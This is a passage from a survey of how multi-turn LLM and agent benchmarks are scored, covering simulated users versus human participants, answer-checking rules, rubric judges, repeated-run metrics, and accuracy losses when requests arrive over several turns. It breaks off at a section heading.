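These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different checkers and counted different things. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that operate everyday apps, reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) were wrong. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten such replies would contain at least one error about 12% of the time, which is much closer to the *τ²-Bench* figures than 1.3% is.

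A simulated user's errors can raise an agent's score as well as lower it. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, separates critical errors that helped the agent succeed when it shouldn't have from those that hindered it. Counting only errors that block the task misses the ones that raise scores. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, flags conversations that the simulated caller has spoiled, for example by never giving a necessary detail or by hanging up in the same turn as giving it. Without this check, an agent could fail through no fault of its own, because the expected final database is based on the caller following instructions.

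Even simulators that follow their instructions can produce different scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AppWorld-UL*, changing the simulated user from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised one of the two scores from 39.2 to 44.5. Many gaps between competing agents are no larger than these differences, so scores obtained with different simulators aren't comparable.

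### Simulated users and people on the same tasks

The largest direct comparison replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants, who together played the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating the customer, up to 77.8%.

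Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators being too easy to deal with. People often begin with something like "I need help with a return", whereas simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number straight away. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 29.0% of people's, and polite ones made up 49.0%, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also seldom complained when the agent made a mistake, and were more likely than people to suggest another approach.

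Four of the 31 simulators were models that developers had trained to behave like users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models followed the role-playing instructions poorly, not because they were more realistic. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. It also included more order numbers and similar identifiers per message than people did (4.8 against 2.6), so giving a lot of detail early doesn't make a simulated customer easier for the agent if the simulator can't keep to its task. Telling a general-purpose model to act more like the people in the study didn't work either. On 50 tasks, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and the match with people's success rates got worse.

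Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers could either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three for each number of successes, from zero to five, that GPT-4o had achieved in five attempts with a simulated customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the same tasks with the same agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts.

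The first of these gaps is partly a result of how the tasks were selected. An agent that can do a task a quarter of the time will still fail five times in a row with probability $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$, so some of the "0%" tasks were easier than that score suggests. The second gap is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so chance would more likely have raised the 60% group on a second try than lowered it.

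Because the tasks were spread evenly over the difficulty levels, the simulated success rate averages 50% by construction. Among American participants, the rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulator's average was about right for the first group and about eleven points too high for the second. Comparing it only with the overall American rate of 45.2% would have hidden this difference.

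A simulator that sounds human doesn't necessarily produce the same results as people. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods using 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. Their own method turns a finished conversation into written instructions about how that customer behaves, and a general-purpose model then plays the same customer on the same task. They can then check whether the agent fails where it failed with the real person, and in the same way. Their method reproduced people's outcomes better than other persona-based simulators did, but the methods that scored best on resembling people were often not the ones that came closest on outcomes. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that their training can't guarantee the removal of every trace of how the original conversation turned out, so some of that information could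 leak into the replay test. They also tested customers generated without the target conversation, which avoids this problem.

### Too easy or too hard

Laban and colleagues argue that simulation understates how difficult real conversations are. Their simulated user always supplies every necessary detail by the end, and never misunderstands a term, gives up in frustration or wants something impossible. They cite ChatBench, an experiment in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for customer service, where most simulators made the agent appear to perform better than it did with people.

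But that evidence doesn't carry over easily to sharded conversations, because the τ-bench customer gives more information at once than a real person would, while the sharded user gives only one small fact per message. Shard size doesn't seem to matter much, since Laban and colleagues found similar losses with larger shards as long as the conversation had at least two turns. But the sharded user doesn't correct wrong assumptions, which probably does make the test harder than talking to a real person. A simulated customer's mistakes can also make a test too hard. When they make 12% or 13% of conversations impossible to complete, even a perfect agent can't score much above 87%.

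In the experiment on image requests, the assistant trained with the patient user outperformed the original with people too, but by less than in simulation. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants each describe photographs to the original assistant or the trained one, answering as many of its questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant's advantage in similarity to the target, measured on text and images, was 0.014 to 0.034, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation. Participants wrote their own opening requests, with a median of 74 words, and the study had no fixed set of hidden details, which may explain some of the difference.

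The impatient simulated user also couldn't reproduce when participants stopped, because its patience was drawn at random, regardless of how the conversation was going. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the original, even though the results with the trained one were better. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which would mean that good questions shorten a conversation. A simulator with a fixed budget would treat every early stop as lost information.

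It is still unclear whether systems rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. The τ-bench comparisons mostly used one agent, so they measure how much its score changes when people replace the simulator, but not whether another agent would overtake it. The order stayed the same in the image experiment, but that compared only two versions of the same small model. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

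## Which output is scored, and by what rule

In a multi-turn test, the system writes several replies, which the evaluator has to turn into a score. For most tasks, a program finds the replies that contain an answer, extracts the answer, and compares it with the expected result. Errors at any of these steps can change the score, and so can the choice of which reply to count.

### Finding and extracting the answer

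Laban and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini sort each reply into one of seven categories, which they adapted from Herlihy and colleagues. The table gives an example of each from the sales conversation.

| Category | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | Gives a complete answer | "First-quarter sales were 40,000." |
| Clarification | Asks one short question | "Calendar or fiscal?" |
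| Interrogation | Asks several questions | "Calendar or fiscal? Which region? Before or after tax?" |
| Hedging | Gives several answers for different cases | "40,000 for the calendar quarter, 55,000 for the fiscal one." |
| Discussion | Discusses the request without answering or asking | "That depends on when the company's year starts." |
| Refusal | Declines and asks nothing | "I don't have enough information." |
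| Missing | Is empty | |

Only answer attempts go on to the next step. A reply in any other category doesn't affect the score, because the simulated user then reveals another shard. This is odd for hedged replies. A reply that gives both figures, each labelled, would satisfy a user who knows which quarter they mean, but it never counts as correct, and the system still has to give only 55,000 in a later reply.

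Models surround their answers with explanations and follow-up questions, so GPT-4o-mini extracts the part to be scored, such as a number or a piece of code. In the conversations that Laban and colleagues inspected by hand, 95.2% of replies were categorized correctly and 97.0% of answers were extracted successfully, though only 93.4% in the Python task. If only the last reply counts, an extraction error there causes a correct answer to be scored as wrong. A later reply can make up for the error if any correct attempt counts, as happened in some of the inspected conversations.

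### Comparing the answer with the key

In the arithmetic task, a standard program strips the formatting and requires an exact match with the correct number. In the Python task, the evaluator runs the function on test inputs with a time limit, so any function that works will pass.

Scoring database queries takes more care because a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. If a company's fiscal year starts in January, a query for calendar first-quarter sales returns the same figure as one for fiscal first-quarter sales. Laban and colleagues therefore run each query on several databases and require its results to match the reference query's on all of them. Earlier work found that such coincidences become negligible with enough databases.

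Commands to other software are harder to compare, because the evaluator often can't run them and has to check them against a reference command. Agarwal and colleagues used two checkers to score the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs on 155,611 requests from five datasets. The Berkeley leaderboard's checker marked 35.1% correct, and their own marked 85.8%. The Berkeley checker rejected commands that listed items in a different order, left out a setting whose default value was already right, or differed from the reference in capitalisation. On Berkeley's own data the two checkers nearly agreed (84.1% and 86.7%), so most of the gap comes from using a checker on data it wasn't built for. The new checker may be too lenient in places, since it accepts longer text values that are only close in meaning to the reference, although Agarwal and colleagues reviewed random entries by hand.

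Strict format checking can also distort comparisons between conversations and single prompts. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to handle instructions split across turns. On software commands, two of the trained models then scored higher in conversation than they had on complete prompts before training. The paper attributes this to the checker, which had rejected some correct commands for their format until the models learned the expected format in training.

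### Checking what the system leaves behind

An agent that books flights or edits files changes something that an evaluator can inspect. In τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service test, each task has a single correct outcome under company policy. The evaluator compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the reference solution produces, and checks that the agent's messages contain certain facts, such as a refund total. The agent has to pass both checks, but the steps it takes aren't scored.

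The successor, τ²-Bench, can also check whether the agent made the expected calls to the software, and each task specifies which checks count. *Veritas* (2026), which generates checkers for agent tasks, points out that in 24 airline tasks the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. Presumably these are requests that the agent should refuse or can answer by looking something up. The other checks have to distinguish a correct refusal from silence, because the database comparison can't.

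Those checks can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-use tests, describes a τ²-Bench conversation in which the user cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all five expected changes, left the database in the correct state and reported $708, the sum of the remaining fares of $402 and $306. The benchmark failed it because the answer key required the text "1628". Text matching can also pass a wrong answer. For example, if the checker searches all of the assistant's messages for "55,000", an assistant that reports 55,000 and then withdraws it will pass.

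τ³-Bench, the next version, includes written statements of what the agent should do. A different paper with the same title as the audit, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), had three LLM judges rate how well these statements matched the task descriptions. The match was perfect for the airline tasks but averaged 0.83 out of 1 for retail. The low retail score doesn't necessarily mean that the statements are wrong. The designers wrote the database and the descriptions separately, so a sound statement can depend on a fact that appears only in the database.

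Some final-state tests are too lenient. For Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work in a command line, *Veritas* made 133 altered versions of correct solutions, for example by deleting the last line that had any effect from a script. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Of these, 15 had the same effect as the original solution and 29 had a different effect, though some of the differences may be harmless.

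### Rubrics and LLM judges

Many replies have no single correct answer to compare with. For these, evaluators write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each one. Deshpande and colleagues write a separate rubric for each conversation and report fair agreement between their judge and experienced human raters.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, test how chatbots respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the user's messages in 718 conversations, 419 of them with three to five user turns, and revised or added criteria such as "Provides 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline". Each model writes all of its own replies. Three LLM judges see the whole conversation but apply the criteria only to the last reply, and the majority decides. If $\ell_i$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$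 is the weight that the clinician gave it, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, use a stricter formula for conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way. With $v_j$ equal to 1 if the final reply meets requirement $j$, the result is

$$\text{pass} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j,$$

so one missed requirement fails the task.

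Giving partial credit and requiring every criterion to be met can produce very different scores for the same replies. The best model in *DistressBench* earned 88.4% of the weighted score but met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations, while the median model earned 71.4% and met every criterion in 2.3%. In the part of *COMPLEXIF* that uses rubrics, models met 90.6% of individual items but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model, because tasks average 6.8 items.

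Scores also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues gave identical replies to three judges, a model's pass rate differed by an average of 7.1 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient. But the judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, so rubric scores are better for comparing models under the same judge than as absolute figures. Programs checked some requirements, such as word counts, and those results don't depend on a judge.

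Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. In *DistressBench*, reply length and score correlated at 0.43 within a task, and the top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, that model dropped from first to seventh. They note that the adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan adds words.

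### Four rules for which turn counts

An evaluator can score the last output, give credit for any correct attempt, require every turn to be correct, or check only the final state. Suppose the user in the sales example also asks the assistant to enter the figure in a report. Two conversations show how the rules differ.

In the corrected conversation, the assistant answers 40,000 in turn 1 and enters that figure in the report. In turn 2 the user writes "fiscal", and the assistant answers 55,000 and changes the report.

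In the spoiled conversation, the assistant asks "Calendar or fiscal?" in turn 1. In turn 2 the user writes "fiscal", and the assistant gives the figure as 55,000 and enters it in the report. In turn 3 the user asks it to repeat the figure, and it says 40,000 but does not change the report.

| Rule | Corrected conversation | Spoiled conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Last output | Pass | Fail |
| Any correct attempt | Pass | Pass |
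| Every turn | Fail | Fail |
| Final state | Pass | Pass |

The spoiled conversation passes under the final-state rule because the report is correct, even though the last thing the user read was wrong. If the assistant had also changed the report to 40,000, the conversation would fail under this rule but still pass under the any-correct rule.

Requiring every turn to be right is strict, and many evaluators would average over the turns instead. The corrected conversation then has one good turn out of two, and the spoiled one has two out of three if a useful question counts as a good turn. Averaging therefore ranks the spoiled conversation higher, which reverses the ranking from scoring only the last output.

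Scoring each turn also requires deciding what the assistant should have known at the time. The answer of 40,000 in turn 1 is wrong if scored against the resolved request. If scored against the conversation so far, it reflects one of two reasonable readings, and the assistant's fault was to state it as fact. Shil and Samui (2026) argue in *SKG-Eval* that a turn's score should depend on everything up to that turn and nothing after it.

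Shil and Samui's system uses a language model to extract the facts in each reply, stores them in a graph, and looks for conflicts between new facts and old ones, such as two different values for the same quantity. It is designed not to penalise legitimate revisions, so ideally it would accept the change to 55,000 after the user wrote "fiscal" and flag the unexplained return to 40,000. To score a whole conversation, they combine the turn scores and give recent turns more weight, a compromise between averaging over every turn and scoring only the last output.

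### Stopping at the first correct attempt

Laban and colleagues use the any-correct rule for the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. A conversation ends when the evaluator marks an attempt correct or the user has no shards left. Their simulation would end the spoiled conversation after turn 2 with full marks.

For a given conversation, the any-correct rule can never give a lower score than the last-output rule, because a correct last output is itself a correct attempt. The two rules agree in the FULL condition, where the model gets the whole instruction in one message and replies once. In the SHARDED condition, where details arrive over several turns, a five-shard problem allows up to five graded attempts, and an early guess that happens to be right ends the conversation. Stopping early can therefore raise the SHARDED scores but not the FULL scores, which makes the gap between them look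 smaller. In this respect, the loss that Laban and colleagues report is an underestimate. Their transcripts can't show by how much, because each conversation stops at the first correct answer, before the model could replace it with a wrong one.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, the 2026 replication with five models, scores the last output using the original evaluators. This rule is stricter and widens the gap if conversations continue after a correct answer, because models can later replace it with a wrong one. If conversations stop at the first correct answer, the two rules agree. The replication also used newer models and the least random setting for generating text, so a difference between the two studies' results can't be attributed to the rule alone.

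The any-correct rule doesn't fit captions and summaries, because they are scored from 0 to 100 rather than marked right or wrong. In these two tasks, Laban and colleagues treat every reply as an attempt and grade its whole text. They define a run's score as the level of success "by the end of the simulation", which suggests that the last reply counts, but they don't say whether a better earlier reply could count instead. If the last reply counts, their average over six tasks combines two rules, because four tasks accept any correct attempt and the other two are scored on the last reply.

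The summary task also shows how scoring can hide a forgotten instruction. Models had to keep summaries within 300 words, but in longer conversations they often exceeded this limit. The grading method favours long summaries, so Laban and colleagues cut overlong ones to 300 words before grading. This is fair to the models that kept to the limit, but a model loses little by exceeding it.

### Giving credit for earlier turns

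Rein and colleagues compared two of these rules. In the alternative version of *DistressBench*, a criterion counts as met if any of the model's replies meets it, except that every reply must be free of harmful content. They applied both versions to 41 multi-turn conversations, which gave 1,500 verdicts. Switching to the alternative changed 202 verdicts (13.5%), 193 of them from "not met" to "met". The main text describes the 13.5% as additional criteria met, but the net gain is 12.3% by the count in the appendix.

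The judges' verdicts matched the clinicians' 91.2% of the time under the final-turn rule (chance-corrected agreement $\kappa$ = 0.810) and 83.2% of the time under the alternative ($\kappa$ = 0.612). But the clinicians had been told to grade the final turn, so judges who did the same were bound to agree with them more often. Rein and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a check that their judges followed the rule, not as evidence that the rule is right.

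Labels for each turn could have provided that evidence. The same three clinicians rated 492 individual replies for safety and for whether they would be acceptable to send. Their agreement ($\kappa$) was about 0.03 for safety and about 0.05 for acceptability, compared with 0.64 when they applied the rubrics to final replies. Rein and colleagues withdrew the analysis.

$\kappa$ can be close to zero even when raters seldom disagree, because chance agreement is very high when nearly all the labels are the same. On the criteria about avoiding moralising, the clinicians agreed on 85.9% of verdicts, yet $\kappa$ was only 0.206. The same effect may explain part of the result for individual turns, where the questions were also broad. On the rubrics, clinicians agreed most on criteria about whether specific content was present (92.8% for disclaimers and 89.5% for crisis resources) and least on whether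 the reply had recognised the user's distress (75.1%). Narrow questions about a turn, such as whether the assistant gave a figure before it knew which quarter the user meant, would probably produce more reliable labels than a general rating of safety.

Rein and colleagues justify the final-turn rule by arguing that the final reply is the one the user receives. That is less convincing for a chat, where the earlier replies are still on the screen. They examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a criterion about resources. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had offered a route to human help that the last reply left out. Clinicians may well want the crisis line repeated at the end, but a model that gave it two messages earlier has done more than one that never gave it, and the final-turn rule doesn't distinguish between them.

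Some criteria can't be applied to a final reply. Xu and colleagues found 462 rubric items, about 4% of the total, that concerned a particular earlier response or the whole conversation. Because *COMPLEXIF* scores only the final response, they removed these items, along with 17 tasks that had no others. This kept the scoring consistent but removed the criteria for behaviour during the conversation. The loss is small in *COMPLEXIF* because the earlier replies come from another model and are the same for every model under test. The same items would measure the tested model's behaviour if the test used its own earlier replies.

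### The case for and against scoring the final output

An assistant can acceptably reach 55,000 by asking first, giving both figures, or making a reasonable assumption and correcting it. An evaluator with an answer key for each turn would have to anticipate all of these routes or mark some acceptable responses wrong, and the problem grows with the length of the conversation. The final answer is the same whichever route the assistant takes, and tasks adapted from existing benchmarks already have an answer key for it.

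Scoring the outcome also gives credit for recovery. Under the end-of-turn check that Agarwal and colleagues use for the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, an agent that sends a faulty command, reads the error and corrects the command gets full credit. Comparing each command with a reference would penalise the first attempt, even though the user got what they asked for.

The strongest practical argument for scoring the final output may be reliability. Two programs that compare an answer of 55,000 with a reference of 55,000 will always agree, whereas three clinicians rating the same turn agreed little beyond chance. Until someone shows that turn labels are reliable in a given setting, a benchmark that depends on them may be measuring noise.

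However, final-output scoring assumes that the conversation continues. In the corrected conversation, the assistant passes because the user wrote "fiscal". A real user might not know that the records held two figures, and would leave with 40,000. A simulated user supplies the missing detail every time, so the assistant gets credit for an answer it reached only after the user corrected its mistake. The score also doesn't show whether the assistant asked or guessed.

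Some mistakes can't be undone by a correct answer in a later turn. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that orders 1,500 shares when it should buy 150. A final-state check will catch this mistake only if the simulated environment records trades and the evaluator includes that record in the comparison.

Scoring only the final output also doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. In *DistressBench*, multi-turn conversations scored 68.5% and single-turn ones 74.2%, but Rein and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models got worse over the turns or the multi-turn tasks were harder. Final-output scoring also misses contradictions between turns. Shil and Samui describe replies that look fluent and relevant but conflict with something the assistant said two turns earlier, and they argue that LLM judges are unreliable at spotting such conflicts even when given the whole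 history.

For tasks with a checkable answer, the final output seems the better main score, because scoring errors are easier to find and fix. A few narrow questions about earlier turns, such as whether the assistant acted before it had the details it needed or stated a guess as fact, can cover much of what that score misses. If evaluators report these separately, unreliable turn labels can't affect the main score.

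### Scoring repeated runs

Models don't behave the same way every time, so Laban and colleagues simulate each instruction ten times and get scores $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ between 0 and 100. From these they calculate three measures:

$$\overline{P} = \frac{S_1 + \cdots + S_N}{N}, \qquad A^{90} = Q_{90}, \qquad U_{10}^{90} = Q_{90} - Q_{10}$$

Here $Q_p$ is the $p$th percentile of the scores and $\overline{P}$ is their mean. Aptitude, $A^{90}$, estimates how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability, $U_{10}^{90}$, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Each measure is calculated for every instruction and then averaged over the instructions.

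In their worked example, two models each average 60 over ten instructions. The first always solves six of the instructions and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of them six or seven times out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, these measures change in large jumps. Suppose a model scores 100 on nine of ten runs and 0 on the other. Under linear interpolation, the usual default in statistical software, the 10th percentile is 90, nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. The 90th percentile is 100, so unreliability is 10. If the model fails twice, the two lowest scores are both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability rises to 100, while the mean falls from 90 to 80.

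| Successes in ten runs | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unreliability is 100 for any instruction that the model solves between two and eight times out of ten, and aptitude is 100 for any instruction that it solves at least twice. Averaged over many instructions, unreliability is therefore roughly the percentage that the model solves two to eight times. It also depends on how percentiles are calculated, because some definitions take the lowest of ten scores as the 10th percentile, which makes unreliability 100 at nine successes too.

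A fall in the mean also tends to raise unreliability by itself. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each instruction on every run, its expected unreliability over ten runs is about 30. At 80% it is about 65. A large rise in unreliability still shows that the losses are spread over many instructions, not concentrated in a few that the model now always fails.

The last column of the table uses a measure from τ-bench called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is

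$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With $k = 1$ it is the mean. It falls in smaller steps than unreliability does, and it distinguishes eight successes from five. In the worked example with a mean of 60, pass^4 is 60% for the model that always solves six instructions and about 12% for the one that solves nine of them some of the time. The τ-bench team reported in 2024 that GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

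pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Xu and colleagues use pass@8 to decide whether a task is solvable, and keep it if any of eight replies from a strong model meets every requirement. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will pass that filter on about 90% of tasks, but the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is less than one in 60,000.

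## How accuracy changes when details arrive over several turns

Most later work on this question builds on a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues. They gave 15 models the 600 instructions whole (FULL), as a list of shards (CONCAT) and one shard per turn (SHARDED). Ten runs produced more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

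### Losses in the original experiment

Scores were 39% lower on average in SHARDED conversations than with FULL instructions. CONCAT scores were about 95% of FULL, so rewording is not the main reason for the drop. The 39% is an average of the relative losses for each model on each task, so Command A's drop in summary score from 24.3 to 4.9 counts as an 80% loss, although the difference is only 19 points. The table shows the scores themselves, averaged over the models.

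| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Software commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Arithmetic | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries (13 models) | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores fell for every combination of model and task except Command A on captions, whose score rose from 27.7 to 27.9. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Arithmetic and database queries started level, but arithmetic fell 27 points and database queries fell 52.

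Stronger models didn't hold up better. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B both lost about 38% of their scores, though GPT-4.1 started much higher. Extra reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before replying, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were also 33% longer than the other models', and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with what the user said.

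Aptitude, the score in a model's best runs, fell by 16% from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs, rose by 112%. The gap was about 50 points for a typical SHARDED instruction, so a model that failed one conversation would often have succeeded in another with the same content. Part of the rise in unreliability follows from the lower average alone, but the models could still solve most of these problems some of the time.

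Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into anything from two to eight shards and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, given over two turns, and splitting the instruction further made little difference.

The researchers hypothesize that models lose accuracy over several turns when a task requires writing something new, has several requirements, and is one where any new detail can change the whole answer. The translation test described earlier, which showed no loss, lacks the last of these properties.

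### Newer models

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, a replication from September 2026, tested five models on 627 sharded instructions from the same six task families. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from FULL to SHARDED by an average of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The losses were again large on software commands and database queries, while summaries were the most stable. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest loss.

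These gaps look smaller than those in the original experiment, but some of the difference comes from the setup, because GPT-4o's gap was also smaller in the replication. Averaging the six scores that Laban and colleagues report for GPT-4o gives 0.73 for FULL and 0.45 for SHARDED, a gap of 0.28, compared with 0.19 in the replication. Besides the differences in scoring and randomness mentioned earlier, the replication limited replies to 1,000 tokens. It is therefore safer to compare models within the replication, where GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Models seem to be improving, but slowly by this measure. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 are the newest models in any of the experiments described here, and stronger ones have come out since.

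### When the user changes the request

Tack and colleagues built conversations in which the user reveals details, revises them and switches tasks, doing each twice in the main experiment. The table shows accuracy with the complete request and then with the evolving one.

| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web search | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
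| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |

All nine models that Tack and colleagues tested lost a similar amount on arithmetic, between 16 and 22 points. The software engineering results are harder to interpret. Grok 4.20, GPT 5.1 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero, which Tack and colleagues attribute, at least for some of the agents, to running out of tool calls. They give GPT 5.1 as an example of an agent that easily used up its 100 calls per turn, and they found that models spent nearly all of their calls searching through files. They had doubled the allowance for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 because these models reached the limit more readily.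 The zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether a model kept track of the request, and the software engineering scores can't be used to rank the models.

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately on GPT 5.5. In arithmetic, it scored 99.0 on complete requests, 96.0 when the user revealed details late, 97.0 when the user revised them and 87.5 when the user switched tasks. With all three kinds of change, it scored 80.5. Sharding also tests late details, and GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on sharded arithmetic, compared with the three points GPT 5.5 lost here. The user in this test revealed details only twice, and the conversations differ in other ways, but newer models probably handle simple late details in easy problems much better than models from early 2025 did.

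The same doesn't hold for harder tasks. In web search, two late details cut GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65 to 46, while all six changes together lowered it only to 57. Tack and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally falls as the changes become more varied. That is clear in arithmetic, but the other results are less regular and come from only 100 search questions, 100 database questions and 50 software problems.

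To find out why task switches are hard, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of an arithmetic conversation to state what the user currently wanted. An LLM judge marked its statements correct 98% of the time after two late details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Much of the accuracy lost after task switches may come from misunderstanding the current request.

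### When the answer has to be looked up

Many assistants search documents and base their answers on the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user reveals a question over several turns, both the search query and the text the model reads change. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this with 750 questions that each require several linked facts. Answering one of them requires finding the state where the radio station WEKL transmits, then that state's largest city, then when the Real Housewives series from that city began. In the conversation version, the user first asks when "a certain series" started and mentions WEKL only in the fourth message.

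The experiment covered ten models, each tested with seven search methods and with no search, and ran each question five times, for a total of 1.5 million conversations. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer, and only the best attempt in each conversation counted. Spreading the question over several turns lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points (16.3%) when it contained only the latest. Without search, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0.

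GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model in the study, fell from 57.4 to 52.0 when the query contained all the messages. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability rose from 7.6 to 15.0. Some of its runs improved and others got worse, so its average changed little. Across all ten models, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by 1.9 points.

Handa and Azad also used CONCAT to separate the accuracy lost by rewording the question as clues from the accuracy lost by spreading the clues over several turns. The table shows both losses, in points, for three of the search methods and for models answering without search.

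| Search method | Cost of rewording | Cost of spreading | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense retrieval, which compares the meaning of texts | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which has a language model pick out the names first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Rewording the question caused most of the drop in keyword search performance. BM25 found 45.6% of the passages needed for the answer with the original question, but only 18.6% with the clues listed in one message. Phrases like "a certain series" and "that place" don't help a keyword search. HippoRAG's scores barely changed with the rewording, presumably because the names in the question stayed the same.

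The negative numbers mean the models did better with the clues spread over several turns than with the same clues in one message. Handa and Azad attribute this to repeated searches, which can find passages that a single search missed. Counting only the best attempt probably contributes too, so the table probably understates how much accuracy is lost by spreading the clues.

Scores were lower in SHARDED conversations even when all the right passages were found. Handa and Azad compared 54,876 pairs of conversations in which every passage required for the answer was found in both the FULL and the SHARDED version. The average score was 73.7 for FULL and 62.1 for SHARDED. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B, and was largest for the four smallest models.

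### Proposed causes

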